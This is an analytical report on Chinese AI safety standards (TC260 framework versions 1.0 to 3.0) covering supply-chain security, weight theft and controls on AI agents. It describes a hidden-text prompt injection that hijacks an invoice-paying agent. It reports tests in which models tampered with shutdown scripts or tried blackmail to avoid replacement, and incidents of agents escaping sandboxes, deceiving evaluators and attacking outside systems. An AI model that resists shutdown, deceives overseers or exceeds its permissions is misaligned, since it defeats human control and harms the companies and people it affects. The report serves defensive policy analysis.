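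Any policy has to work quickly, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Abilities that closed developers restrict to vetted users could therefore be public within about a year, unless open developers leave them out of their models.

Yuyuan Tantian proposes a middle course that is more concrete than the clause in 2.0. Developers would publish basic capabilities, limit access to some frontier ones, and put access controls and safety tests on the high-risk ones. They would test for dangerous abilities before release, then disclose vulnerabilities, report serious incidents and oversee derived versions. The proposal doesn't specify which test result would move a model from one level to the next. So far, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.AI and Alibaba have each set their own limits.

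## Securing computing platforms, software and the supply chain

Alibaba can keep the parameters of its flagship Qwen model private only as long as nobody steals them. In section 4.1.3 of version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 has three clauses on the machines and software around a model, but no measure in that version mentions theft.

| Clause in 1.0 | What TC260 wants | The same job in ordinary IT |
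|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3(b) | Platforms that host many models detect and contain attacks, so that these don't reach the models | Keeping one cloud customer's break-in away from the others |
| 4.1.3(c) | Operators build and run computing platforms safely and without interruption | Backup power, spare servers |
| 4.1.3(d), first half | Developers consider the supply chain security of chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources | Vetting suppliers |
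| 4.1.3(d), second half | Developers track flaws in hardware and software and repair them promptly | Patching |

### What carries over from ordinary security

All the measures in the table are familiar to security engineers, and Chinese law already requires many of them. Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, operators grade each computer system from one to five according to who would be harmed if it failed and how badly, and licensed assessors test level-three systems every year. Since September 2021, makers of network products have also had to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Auditors can therefore check these clauses using established tests and trained people, which they can't do for explainability.

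TC260 doesn't define "timely" repair. US federal agencies normally have two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw that attackers are exploiting. If a Chinese standard set a similar deadline, an auditor could check compliance using only the dates each flaw was listed and fixed.

In version 2.0, TC260 added recommendations to check third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and to keep a way to return to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs. Its recommended standard for AI computing platforms, GB/T 45958, took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. After the release of version 3.0, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry bodies could pass incident reports and other shared knowledge to users and security companies.

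AI companies also make ordinary security mistakes. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became famous, the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek quickly secured it. A competent operator following 4.1.3(c) would have caught the problem without any knowledge of AI.

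The word "uninterrupted" in the same clause fits a chatbot service better than a training run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful work because the software regularly saved the model's state and restarted from the last saved copy. For training, the clause can only sensibly mean quick recovery. Each saved copy also contains a complete set of weights that somebody could steal, so an operator who follows the clause well has more to protect.

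### Model files and tools as a way in

AI adds components to the supply chain that ordinary software lacks. Chuvakin (2025), in Google Cloud's guidance *Same same but also different*, calls AI supply chains more intricate and opaque than traditional ones, and names data poisoning, flaws in training frameworks and model tampering as significant risks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government cybersecurity agency, warns that a pre-trained model may already be compromised when an organisation adopts it.

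TC260's list in 4.1.3(d) omits pre-trained models. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* covers them in a separate chapter, alongside chapters on data, software, and infrastructure and hardware. A developer could bring a downloaded model under the clause by classifying it as software or data, but the omission is odd because the same TC260 document describes building on other people's models as common practice.

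A model file can be dangerous even if the model inside it is harmless. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run any program. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two such files on Hugging Face. Each began with instructions that connected to an outside computer and let whoever controlled that computer give commands. The rest of each file was broken, and Hugging Face's scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous instructions, so it didn't flag them. Python runs the instructions as it reads them, so the attack would have finished before Python reached the broken part. Hugging Face removed the files within a day and changed the scanner.

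The clause for a platform like Hugging Face is 4.1.3(b), though the company is American and the wording fits loosely. TC260 wants to stop attacks on a platform from harming the models it hosts, whereas here a hosted file threatened the people who downloaded it. Hugging Face was already scanning for malicious files, so it could have claimed to comply even though its scanner missed these two. A better rule would require platforms to refuse formats that can carry instructions. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, stores only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. An auditor can check which formats a company accepts by trying to load a harmless pickle file.

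Clause 4.1.3(d) applies more directly to a case from March 2026. Attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a vulnerability scanner the project used when building its software. The infected versions collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them. The public index of Python packages removed both versions within hours.

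The two halves of the clause conflict in this case. Teams that installed updates immediately, a reasonable way to achieve timely repair, were the most exposed, and the attackers got in through a tool that careful teams use to find flaws. A workable compromise, which even a small company can manage, is to install fixes for known flaws at once, hold other updates for a few days while security companies examine them, and accept only files whose cryptographic hash matches a recorded value.

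Some weaknesses never get an official patch. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using a weakness researchers had published in 2023 to take over clusters running Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many machines, and mine cryptocurrency on them. Ray's developer disputed that it was a flaw, because it expects customers to run Ray only inside a trusted network. A company that waited for a patch could have formally met 4.1.3(d) and still lost control of its chips. TC260 lists this kind of harm in Framework 1.0 as malicious consumption of computing resources, and in 3.0 it adds the hijacking of training jobs. The remedy is to keep such systems off the public internet, which an outsider can check with a simple scan.

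### Signing models

Model signing lets a recipient check that a model came from a known publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in one document and signs that document. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The publisher can sign with a long-term secret key, or prove control of an account and receive a certificate that lasts only minutes. A public log records signatures made with these short-lived certificates.

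Signing improves on the bare hash check for a running model because it ties the hash to an identity. It is also quick, since a fast machine can hash even a terabyte of parameters in minutes. But a signature, like a matching hash, is no evidence that a model is safe, because whoever uploaded the two files to Hugging Face could have signed them.

Signing also works only if recipients check the signatures. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses an open model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. If each person who modified a model signed the new version and named its parent, the signatures would provide a record of descent, which Hugging Face currently relies on uploaders to report honestly in a description field. TC260 could make 4.1.3(d) much easier to test by requiring this for models that companies deploy, because the altered-parameter test for a running model would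 also work for signatures.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of the entire training run. In risk 2.1.4(a) of version 3.0, TC260 attributes weight theft to flaws and backdoors in chips, in the software that assigns work to them, and in the networks between them. However, an insider may be able to steal weights without exploiting a flaw. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

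The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. It defines each level by the strongest attacker the defences should stop, and roughly describes that attacker's resources.

| RAND level | Attackers to stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
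| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

RAND urgently recommended, among other measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them. It thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

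Developers still build on RAND's scale of security levels. Google DeepMind now applies "Security Level 2+" to misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This combines RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which RAND places at level 3. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 that requires two people to approve access to the model's weights. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop states that specifically target the company.

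These commitments are voluntary, and Chinese companies are mostly absent from them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published policies, none from a Chinese company, although Zhipu, now Z.AI, had made the promise.

Anthropic's standard also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights are much larger than the answers sent to users. Suppose a server sends text to 1,000 users at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, for a total of about 200 kilobytes a second. If the operator capped outgoing data at that rate, a thief would need 81 days to remove a 1.4-terabyte model, even using the whole allowance. Without a cap, at one gigabyte a second, the theft would take 23 minutes. Real services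 also send images and formatting, so the cap has to be looser, but even at ten times the rate the thief would need eight days.

An auditor could test the cap by having the company's staff try to copy out a file of random numbers as large as the model, and timing how long it takes for someone to notice. The cap would not stop a person from carrying the model out on a disk, so the auditor would also have to check physical access. None of this needs new science, and a clause on theft could have required it in 2024.

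### Whether capability sets the level

DeepMind gives stronger protection to models that could help more with a serious attack. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models has a related rule that a signatory doesn't need to protect a model's weights if a more capable model is openly downloadable, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

TC260 has used capability in each version of the framework, though never as the only basis for a grade. The registration threshold in section 5.1 of version 1.0 depends on a system's computing and reasoning capacities, but TC260 gives no number, whereas the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The five risk levels in version 2.0 are based on capability, setting and scale of use. Principle 1.2 of version 3.0 lists the same three factors, and a three-page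 appendix covers the grading.

Combining the three factors makes sense for a system in use, because a modest model that runs a power grid can do more damage than a more capable one that writes poems. It works less well for deciding how carefully to guard weights. A laboratory's newest model may have no users or applications for months, yet be the file a foreign intelligence service most wants. If the three factors counted equally, that model could get a low grade when its theft would do the most harm. A weight-security standard could avoid this by letting a high capability score set the level of protection on its own.

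DeepSeek has set its own levels for releasing model weights. According to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company may publish the weights of a model weaker than the best open one. A model that matches or beats the best open one needs an analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and, before any open release, an evaluation without guardrails. If a model matches the global frontier, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

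The levels are relative, so a model's level can fall when a competitor publishes a stronger model, even though the first is as dangerous as before. They also cover release but not theft. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to publish must also be able to protect it from theft, and at the top level DeepSeek would need the kind of security that RAND describes.

### When supply is cut off

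TC260 uses "supply chain security" to cover both tampering, in which a chip, library or model arrives with something harmful in it, and interruption of supply. Risk 3.1.3(c) in version 1.0 concerns only interruption. TC260 warns that certain countries may use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain, cutting off chips, software and tools. In version 3.0, it adds services to the list under risk 2.1.4(c). Service cutoffs have already happened. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based.

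OhmyNews considers 2.1.4(c) the most notable clause in the new version, because it treats American technology controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. The classification is strange, since an export ban is a government's decision, not a property of the technology. There is still a safety argument for including the controls, because a hospital that can't replace a failed chip may lose its diagnostic system, and a company that loses access to a foreign supplier also loses its security updates. But most of the harm TC260 describes is to China's development, which justifies industrial policy more than a safety measure.

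In a study of China's high-density computing, Chinese engineers Wang Zhihong, Gong Zhenwei and colleagues (2026) distinguish supply-chain risk from network security more clearly, listing them as separate challenges. They also cite an incomplete software stack that depends heavily on others, and recommend an industrial chain under China's own control.

The measures against interruption differ too. A company can hold spare parts, buy from a second supplier, and write software that runs on more than one maker's chips. An auditor could test these measures by switching off everything from one supplier for a day and measuring how much of the service kept working. Replacing a chip supplier for training is harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for running the model.

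A company can guard against tampering by accepting only signed firmware, inspecting samples of hardware and watching for unexpected network traffic. Stocking spare parts doesn't help, because the spares can be compromised too.

Both problems arose in 2025 with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. In April, the US government stopped its sale to China by requiring a licence, then relented in July. Later that month, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain what it described as backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

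Measures against interruption can also make tampering easier. A company that prepares for export bans will run chips from several makers, and must track and repair separate drivers and libraries for each. In 2.1.4(a) of version 3.0, TC260 warns that security problems can spread between computing resources of different origins and types. But a company with two kinds of chip can also run the same calculation on both and investigate if the results differ by more than rounding errors would explain. This could expose a chip that corrupts results, though not one that secretly sends data elsewhere.

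## Limiting and stopping AI agents

Securing servers doesn't prevent an AI agent from misusing access that its owner gave it. For the worst cases, TC260 proposes switching the system off, using what version 2.0 of the framework calls "circuit breakers and one-click control" (quoted by Sheehan and Singer). TC260 also changed its loss-of-control scenario in that version, which now starts with a sudden leap in an AI system's intelligence, according to The Standard.

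A circuit breaker, like the one in a household fuse box, acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. One-click control lets a person decide when to stop the agent and do it quickly. A company whose agent pays bills could use both, with software that freezes the agent after ten payments in an hour and a button that lets the finance director freeze it at any time. The wording that Sheehan and Singer quote doesn't specify what should trip the breaker, who may press the button or how fast the agent must stop.

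Both devices are for emergencies. Most problems with agents will be smaller, such as a wrong refund or a leaked file, and a company would rather prevent them than shut everything down. TC260 addressed these everyday problems in version 3.0. Clause 2.2.1 lists four groups of agent risk: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, unsafe tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Appendix 2 provides a framework for managing these risks.

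### The agent appendix in version 3.0

OhmyNews reports four measures from the appendix: a unique identity, minimum permissions, human approval and a clean retirement. The Chinese text surely has detail that OhmyNews omits. A two-part guide for companies on Mondaq, by lawyers who advise on agent platforms, recommends much the same steps and explains how to carry them out.

**Unique identity.** Each agent gets its own account, and the company records which person, department or process it acts for. Agents must not share a powerful account. If five agents use one login and one of them deletes a customer file, the log shows only the login, and the company has to freeze all five to stop one. With separate accounts, it can see which agent did it and freeze only that one. China already has a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, according to OhmyNews. GB/Z documents rank below the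 recommended GB/T standards. A unique identity doesn't prevent harmful actions, though, because an agent that an attacker has hijacked still logs in under its own name.

**Minimum permissions.** An agent gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The Mondaq guide adds that an agent shouldn't have more access than the employee who delegates to it, or pass all its access to agents it starts.

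A company can write "never pay more than 10,000 yuan" in an agent's instructions, but other text that the agent reads may override this. If the company sets the limit at the bank, no wording can change it. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a software vendor's list of the controls in Singapore's guidance, also calls for enforcing minimum access through authentication rather than instructions.

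Even a well-placed limit can't cover everything the owner meant. In a Mondaq article on embodied AI, the Chinese law firm Han Kun points out that telling a robot to "complete the purchase" doesn't authorise it to choose any supplier, promise any price and pay. The agent may be technically able to do all three. Permissions can narrow the range of possible mistakes, but the company still depends on the agent's judgement within those permissions.

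**Human approval.** A person has to confirm high-risk operations before they happen. Companies need a list of what counts as high-risk, and the Mondaq guide offers one that sorts agents into four grades, from assistants that only read and summarise up to agents that can make payments, commit to contracts, or change production systems. It suggests occasional checks afterwards for the low grades. For irreversible actions, it suggests approving them in advance, having two people review them, or having a person carry them out.

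**Monitoring.** TC260 calls for monitoring in Principle 1.5 of version 3.0, though OhmyNews doesn't mention it in its summary of the appendix. A box on autonomous cyberattacks warns that when real-time monitoring, isolation and limits on behaviour are too weak, a model's faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. The Mondaq guide lists signals a company could watch, including unusual numbers of tool calls, the volume of data leaving the company, repeated failures, requests beyond the agent's permissions, and how often people reject the agent's proposals. An agent's written reasoning can also be a signal, if the model still produces reasoning that a monitor can use.

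**Retirement.** Retiring an agent means withdrawing its credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems) and shutting down any processes still running. Companies often forget to do this. SC Media's *Where Programs Fail* describes an agent deployed for a three-month database migration, which can keep its access to the database indefinitely without quarterly reviews of user accounts detecting it. A company that retires 100 agents a year and misses 5% of them will have 15 sets of forgotten credentials that still work after three years. Keys that expire every week unless someone renews them are safer, because if someone forgets, the agent loses access and its users complain.

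### An agent with email and payment access

A company might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices as they arrive by email, check them and pay them. A fraudster could send a false invoice in a real supplier's name, with hidden text telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details, treat the bill as urgent and send copies of other invoices to an outside address.

| Step in the fraud | Measure that could block it | What can still go wrong |
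|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the hidden text | None | The agent may now be working for the fraudster |
| It searches the mailbox for other invoices | Minimum permissions: it can open only the invoice folder | It still sees everything in that folder |
| It emails copies to the fraudster | Minimum permissions: it can write only to suppliers on a list | The fraudster may control a real supplier's mailbox |
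| It changes the supplier's bank details | Minimum permissions: only staff can edit them | The fraudster may persuade the staff |
| It requests the payment | Human approval | The manager may approve without checking |
| It does the same for other suppliers | Monitoring, then the stop button | Some payments go out before anyone notices |
| The fraudster uses the agent's stolen key a year later | Withdrawal of credentials at retirement | Nobody may have recorded the key |

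The table has no row for unique agent identities because they don't block any of these steps. The last two measures depend on them, because a company has to know which agent to stop and which keys to cancel.

Minimum permissions provide most of the protection, even if nobody notices the fraud. None of the limits in the table needs new technology. Meta's 2025 "Rule of Two" also supports limiting permissions. As yeasy explains in *Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it handles untrusted input, it can reach private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three needs supervision or some other reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, but the company could remove one by having accounting software, which can't read hidden text, match each bill against an existing order before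 any payment.

### When approval becomes a formality

The approval step is probably the weakest in the table in practice, although it looks like the strongest. In a case from Mondaq's guide that is almost the same as the example, an AI finance assistant working from a forged invoice recommends an urgent payment, and the manager approves it because the explanation sounds right. The records then show that an authorised person confirmed the payment, so the company may find it harder to recover the money, or even to establish that the agent was at fault, than if the agent had acted alone.

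A high volume of requests makes this worse. If the agent asks for approval of 200 payments a day and the manager spends 20 seconds on each, she spends over an hour a day approving them. If one payment in 2,000 is false, she will see one about every ten working days, and few people stay alert under those conditions. If she has to approve only unusually large payments and payments to new or changed accounts, there may be six a day. She can then spend ten minutes on each in the same hour, which is enough time to phone the supplier on a number she already has.

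The company also has to account for an agent splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If payments above 50,000 yuan need approval, a hijacked agent can make ten payments of 45,000 without it. A cap on the daily total prevents this.

Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Watching an agent and stepping in when it goes wrong may be a better use of attention than confirming every step, so automatic approval isn't necessarily careless. But it only suits actions that someone can undo, which excludes most bank transfers.

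The approval screen should show the original invoice, the supplier's old and new account numbers and the date of the change, all taken straight from the company's records. If the approver relied on a summary written by the agent, a hijacked agent could write a reassuring one.

### What a stop button depends on

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and a rate limit reduces the damage an agent can do before then. Suppose the invoice agent makes a payment every ten seconds, and it takes 15 minutes for an alarm to go off and a person to react. By then the agent has made 90 payments. If the bank accepts only ten payments an hour from that account, at most ten go through in those 15 minutes.

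The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence of how long it can take to notice that AI agents need to be stopped. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A one-click control would not have helped during that week because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it.

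The agents also made the incident harder to notice. On 21 September, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which was about this incident. According to a report carried by Sina News, the panel described an agent that broke out of isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. An agent that gives people false information can defeat both monitoring and human approval at once, even though a company that relies on them may think of them as separate protections.

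Stopping an agent also means stopping every copy of it. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Halting only the agent that first raised suspicion would have left hundreds running. Ordinary company agents can also spread, on a smaller scale, by starting helper agents, scheduling tasks for later or saving keys in their memory. A company can only stop the agents it knows about, so the Mondaq guide starts with an inventory of every agent in the company, including those that employees set up themselves, with the tools and data each one can use.

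Nobody has such a list for open-weight models. In August 2026, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox (a closed test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute. The Standard reports that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. The institute could stop only its own copy of the model.

Both cases happened in tests, and the test of OpenAI's agents asked them to hack, which an invoice agent never has to do. The cases are good evidence that the limits can fail, but a poor guide to how often office agents will break them. Minimum permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Zhang Hongjiang of Tsinghua University told a forum in September that even agents created without a permission may break through and do damage nobody foresaw, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

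Stopping an agent must also be safe. If the company freezes the invoice agent after the bank has sent a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay the same bill again when it restarts. The usual remedy is to give each payment a number and have the bank refuse any number it has already seen. Machines that move sometimes shouldn't stop immediately. For example, a robot lifting a patient shouldn't let go. Han Kun recommends that such systems go into a predetermined safe state when their sensors conflict or conditions fall outside the range they were built for, and that limits on speed and force work independently of the model.

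Automatic circuit breakers can cause the trouble they are meant to contain. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced one that closed the market for the day if a leading index fell by 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days. The regulator then suspended it, saying it had led investors to sell faster as the index neared the limit. An AI agent may not rush to act before it reaches a known cutoff, but businesses that depend on the agent could. An operator therefore needs to know how a breaker would affect others before setting it.

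### Whether models let people stop them

TC260 concludes in version 3.0 that reported tampering with shutdown scripts casts doubt on the "interruptibility" of AI. The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Palisade Research, a US non-profit. In 2025 its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could edit the script that ran the shutdown.

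OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs. In a longer study of 13 models that September, some interfered in up to 97% of runs with certain prompt wordings. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for its agent. This is worrying because companies put most of their rules there.

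The main objection is that the instructions conflicted. The model was told to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, but not which came first. In 2025, two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test, this time stating clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the interference disappeared in the models they tried. They concluded that the models had been confused about what people wanted and were not trying to preserve themselves. Palisade responded by testing clearer wordings of its own, which reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model.

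The DeepMind explanation is probably right for much of the behaviour, because training rewards models for finishing tasks. But it is less reassuring for operators, because real instructions to agents contain many conflicts that nobody noticed when writing them, and an agent that blocks a shutdown only to finish the month's invoices has still failed to stop.

In a June 2025 test, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of an invented firm, where each learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek R1 in 79%. Anthropic said that the setting was artificial and left the models few other options, and that it had seen nothing like this in real use. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation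 was real and 7% of those where it wrote that it was a test. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in a real office, but a low rate in an ordinary safety test would also be weak evidence if the model had recognised it as a test.

The makers of all these models have since replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current agents, but the design lessons have lasted better. Palisade's models could interfere because they had access to the script, and Anthropic's could blackmail because they could read the whole mailbox. Giving the models only the permissions they needed would have prevented both. An operator can also cut off an agent's access without its cooperation by cancelling its keys from a separate machine, unless the agent can break into that machine.

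### Judging the measures

| Measure | Specific | Feasible | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity (3.0) | Yes | Yes, for agents that the company knows about | Yes |
| Minimum permissions (3.0) | Partly, since the minimum depends on the task | Yes for narrow tasks, hard for general assistants | Yes |
| Human approval (3.0) | Partly, without a list of high-risk actions | Yes, if requests are few | Easy to test that it happens, harder to test that it works |
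| Monitoring (3.0) | No, without signals or response times | Partly | Partly, with staged misbehaviour |
| Withdrawal of credentials (3.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control (2.0) | Partly, without a trigger or a time limit | Yes on the operator's own servers, no for downloaded copies | Yes, by drill |

These measures are much easier to check than the clauses on explainability or robustness, mainly because most of them concern accounts, keys and records rather than the inside of a model. An auditor can pick 100 actions from the logs and ask which agent took each one and for whom. She can also try to make an agent open a file outside its task. If she tests the keys of 100 agents the company lists as retired and none of them work on any system, the share of listed agents whose keys still work is very probably below 3%. That test covers only agents on the company's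 list, so she would also have to search the systems for keys that nobody claims.

A company can test whether approval works by planting false requests among the real ones, with its directors' agreement. If the approver rejects all of 20 planted payments, she very probably catches at least 86% of such cases. Companies already test their staff in much the same way with fake phishing emails.

A stop mechanism should be tested with an unannounced drill, in which the auditor asks the company to halt a test agent that has started helper agents and is halfway through a job. The auditor records how long the halt takes, whether any helper is still running, whether any access keys still work, and whether the job resumes correctly afterwards. The drill tests the company's preparation, but there is no good test yet for what a much more capable system would do to avoid being stopped, which is the situation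 TC260 recommended the mechanism for.

*Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark*, a July 2026 draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes 55 more detailed measures covering an agent's perception, memory, decisions and actions. The IETF has not adopted it.

### The May 2026 policy and the coming standard

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a more official text on agents than TC260's appendix, a policy on their use and development. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first time that China has systematically treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right, rather than as one more use of language models.

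The three bodies list "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, according to The Standard. Developers have to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision. This covers more than the stop button in Framework 2.0, which leaves out discovery and recovery. But "get better at" has the same weakness as "constantly improved" in the explainability clause.

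According to AlgeriaTech, the policy also sorts decisions into three levels: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For the invoice agent, changing a supplier's bank details could belong to the first level, paying a known supplier to the second, and sorting the mail to the third. These levels are easier to apply than the term "high-risk", because a developer has to assign every action to one of them. AlgeriaTech also describes filing, testing and recall duties as mandatory in fields such as healthcare and finance. But an article on Mondaq describes the text as a policy document that shows where regulators are heading, so binding duties will probably come from later rules.

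Several voluntary documents add detail. The China Software Industry Association published a standard on the safety of agents' actions in October 2025. On 1 July 2026, TC260 released a practice guide on assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning agents, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from USITO, an American technology trade body in Beijing.

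Guidance outside China largely recommends the same measures. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and June 2026. The framework has sections on agents' identities, their access and the people accountable for them, and LatticeFlow counts 18 risks and 94 controls in it. Like TC260's framework, it is voluntary, but it gives more attention to whether human approval works, including people's tendency to trust a system that has been right before. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has separate chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents but none on retiring them, which the Chinese texts treat as a separate step. In the United States, NIST began with identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing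 standards for identifying and authorising software could apply to agents.

It is mildly reassuring that regulators who don't usually agree do so here, but most of them borrowed these measures from the way companies manage staff accounts. They may therefore have all missed the same risks, particularly those that employees don't pose, such as an agent starting 700 copies of itself over a weekend.

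China is going further than the others by drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters, in an article The Standard carried, that it would be the first in the world. Such a standard can take effect quickly. TC260 published a draft of its mandatory labelling standard in September 2024, and the final version took effect a year later.

The scope of a mandatory standard will matter as much as its wording. The appendix in version 3.0 treats agents much like employees, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a developer's own test, before any customer had used them for that purpose. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real outside systems. China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has, and relies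 instead on duties for developers, standards, security assessments and outside testing. A mandatory standard that applied only once an agent went on sale would not have covered the one large incident so far. One that also covered laboratories could require each of them to show, in a drill, that it can find and halt every agent in a test within a fixed number of minutes.
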